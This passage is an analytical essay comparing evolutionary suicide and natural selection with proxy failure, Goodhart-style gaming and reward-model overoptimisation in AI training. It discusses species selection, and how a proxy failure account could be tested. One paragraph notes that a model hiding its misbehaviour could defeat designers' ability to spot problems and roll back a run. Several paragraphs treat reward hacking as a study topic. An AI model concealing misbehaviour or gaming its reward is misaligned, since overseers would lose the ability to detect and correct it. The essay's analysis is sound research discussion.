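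If only 40% of the young lived to breed, the same change would turn 20% growth per generation into a 20% decline. Species with equal numbers of males and females have not all died out, partly because more young survive when crowding falls.

Even an extremely skewed sex ratio need not wipe out a population. John and colleagues mention *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside insects and distort the sex ratio, as a threat to butterfly populations. But the study they cite, Dyson and Hurst's *Persistence of an extreme sex-ratio bias in a natural population*, describes a population that survived with such a bias.

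### What is left without purpose

Even if a population has no purpose, the lineage comparison still contains a claim about cause and effect: a process that raises one quantity can destroy the conditions the process depends on. A type's share of the population can rise to 100% while the population falls to zero, and selection stops because nothing is left to select. A biologist can check this by measuring the share, the size of the population and the effect of one on the other, without deciding what the population is for.

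The claim is also true of a fire, which spreads until it has burnt its fuel. Natural selection differs because its effects accumulate. Each generation descends mostly from the types that did best in the last one, so a population of grazers can become steadily more destructive to its own pasture. A company can change in a similar way if it promotes the managers who sell most and they win those sales by offering ruinous discounts.

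But this claim doesn't cover many of the failures in machine learning. Training against a reward model needs computers and a score to raise, and bad answers don't use up either. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score could keep rising while the gold score fell. Overoptimisation of a reward model therefore continues until somebody stops it, whereas evolutionary suicide ends when the population goes extinct.

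### Where selection and training differ

Relative fitness is the difference in reproduction that makes one type replace another. Nobody chose it as an estimate of a population's chances of survival, and it can't be swapped for a better measure. A school board, by contrast, chooses a test because it hopes the marks reflect learning, and it can choose another if they don't.

Natural selection also cannot look ahead. Bartlett complained that the article treated an animal's choice of an action too much like the selection of a trait. A person can accept a bad result now for a better one later, whereas selection removes traits that do badly now, even if they would have led to something better. It also cannot hold back a trait that does well now but will cause a disaster later. John and colleagues replied that they meant only that the two processes can play the same role.

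A single training step is like natural selection in that it adjusts the model in response to results the model has already produced. But a training run has designers, who can read the model's answers, predict trouble, stop the run and go back to a saved version, whereas an extinct population cannot be restored. This protection depends on the designers being able to see the problem, so a system that hides its misbehaviour could take that protection away.

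Competitors can sometimes avoid this kind of failure if they foresee it and agree on limits. The economist Robert Frank has pointed out that competing deer would lose nothing if they all halved the size of their antlers, because only relative size decides who wins. Deer can't make such an agreement, but athletes' organisations do something similar when they ban doping.

Relative fitness compares rivals only with each other, so damage that affects every type equally cancels out. Many reward models instead score each answer separately. If training made all the answers worse in a way the reward model could detect, the average score would fall and the developers would notice. Judges that only pick the better of two answers are closer to natural selection, because one answer still wins when both have got worse.

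Populations also compete, which can partly correct the effects of selection within them. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, explains that selection among species has the same requirements as selection among organisms. The species must differ in some trait, the trait must affect whether they survive or give rise to new species, and the new species must inherit it. Geographic range meets these requirements, since widespread species survive better and related species tend to have ranges of similar size.

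Researchers have suggested that large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals benefit individuals but make their species more likely to die out. If so, extinction keeps removing such species, and evolutionary suicide may look rarer than it is because the species alive today are not a fair sample of all those that evolved.

This correction is slow and unreliable. Jablonski notes that rates of change tend to fall at each higher level, so selection among species is generally too slow to build something as complex as a wing, although it can affect how many winged species there are. Most groups of related species are also small, often with only a few members at a time, so chance may decide which ones last. When a population fails, competition lets another take its place but never rescues the one that failed.

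A training run may have no such rivals. A developer can train several models and keep the best, but the measurement used to choose it is another proxy. Competition between developers may remove products that customers can tell are bad, but not if all the developers use the same flawed method. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggested in their commentary on John and colleagues that a regulator could divide agents into teams that pursue different proxies. This would supply some of the missing variety if the teams stayed separate and somebody could tell which had done best.

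### Does the account predict anything?

John and colleagues say that the pressure towards proxy failure doesn't always cause it, because competition or a firm causal link can hold the pressure back. This means that a proxy that diverges from its goal supports their account, but one that doesn't diverge is not evidence against it. An observer can also make a case fit the account by changing what counts as the agent. The arrhythmia trial seems a poor fit if the patients are the agents, since they gained nothing from a good reading. But it fits if the drugs are the agents, since doctors selected them for suppressing extra heartbeats.

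The account does better when it compares cases. It implies that a proxy will diverge more when more depends on it, when there are more ways to raise it without serving the goal, and when the regulator faces no competition. Some commentaries add that a proxy is easier to game when everyone can see how it works. Haig suggests that students may strive harder for excellence if they don't know how their work will be judged. Kentucky's two tests fit the prediction about stakes, but they may also have differed in content, so they don't isolate the effect of stakes.

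The prediction about complexity must be more precise before anyone can test it. Suppose that each way of gaming a proxy takes between 0 and 10 units of effort per point, with every value equally likely, and that each point is worth 3 units of effort. Gaming is worthwhile if at least one way takes less than 3 units. The chance that it isn't worthwhile is 70% with one way, 24% with four and 4% with nine. Complexity makes failure more likely here only because it raises the chance that at least one way takes less than 3 units. Adding a tenth way that takes 9 units would make no difference. The number of causal routes is therefore useful only if one also knows how hard each route is.

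Researchers could test this directly by paying people to label photographs, with pay set by an automatic score. They would randomly vary how many flaws the scoring program has and how hard each is to exploit, and measure the goal, label quality, by checking a sample of the labels by hand. Before collecting any data, they would have to state how much the score and the hand-checked quality should diverge in each group, and what result would count against their hypothesis.

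Gao and colleagues came close to this standard when they settled on their best-of-*n* formula before testing it at higher optimisation pressure. Muir and Howard's model of the Trojan gene also gave a definite prediction. But the first forecast came from extending a fitted curve and the second from population genetics, not from a general theory of proxy failure. So far, the general theory has been more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting what will be found.

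Assigning a goal to an organism can also produce a prediction, as it does for the malaria parasites. If the parasites die to benefit their clone-mates, Reece and colleagues expect a larger share of them to die when they are crowded and when the infection consists of a single clone. If the deaths are a side effect of genes that are useful for something else, there is no particular reason to expect either pattern. In the lineage comparison, saying that survival was the goal adds no prediction, because the equation for a type's share, together with that type's effect on the population's growth, already predicts when evolutionary suicide will happen.
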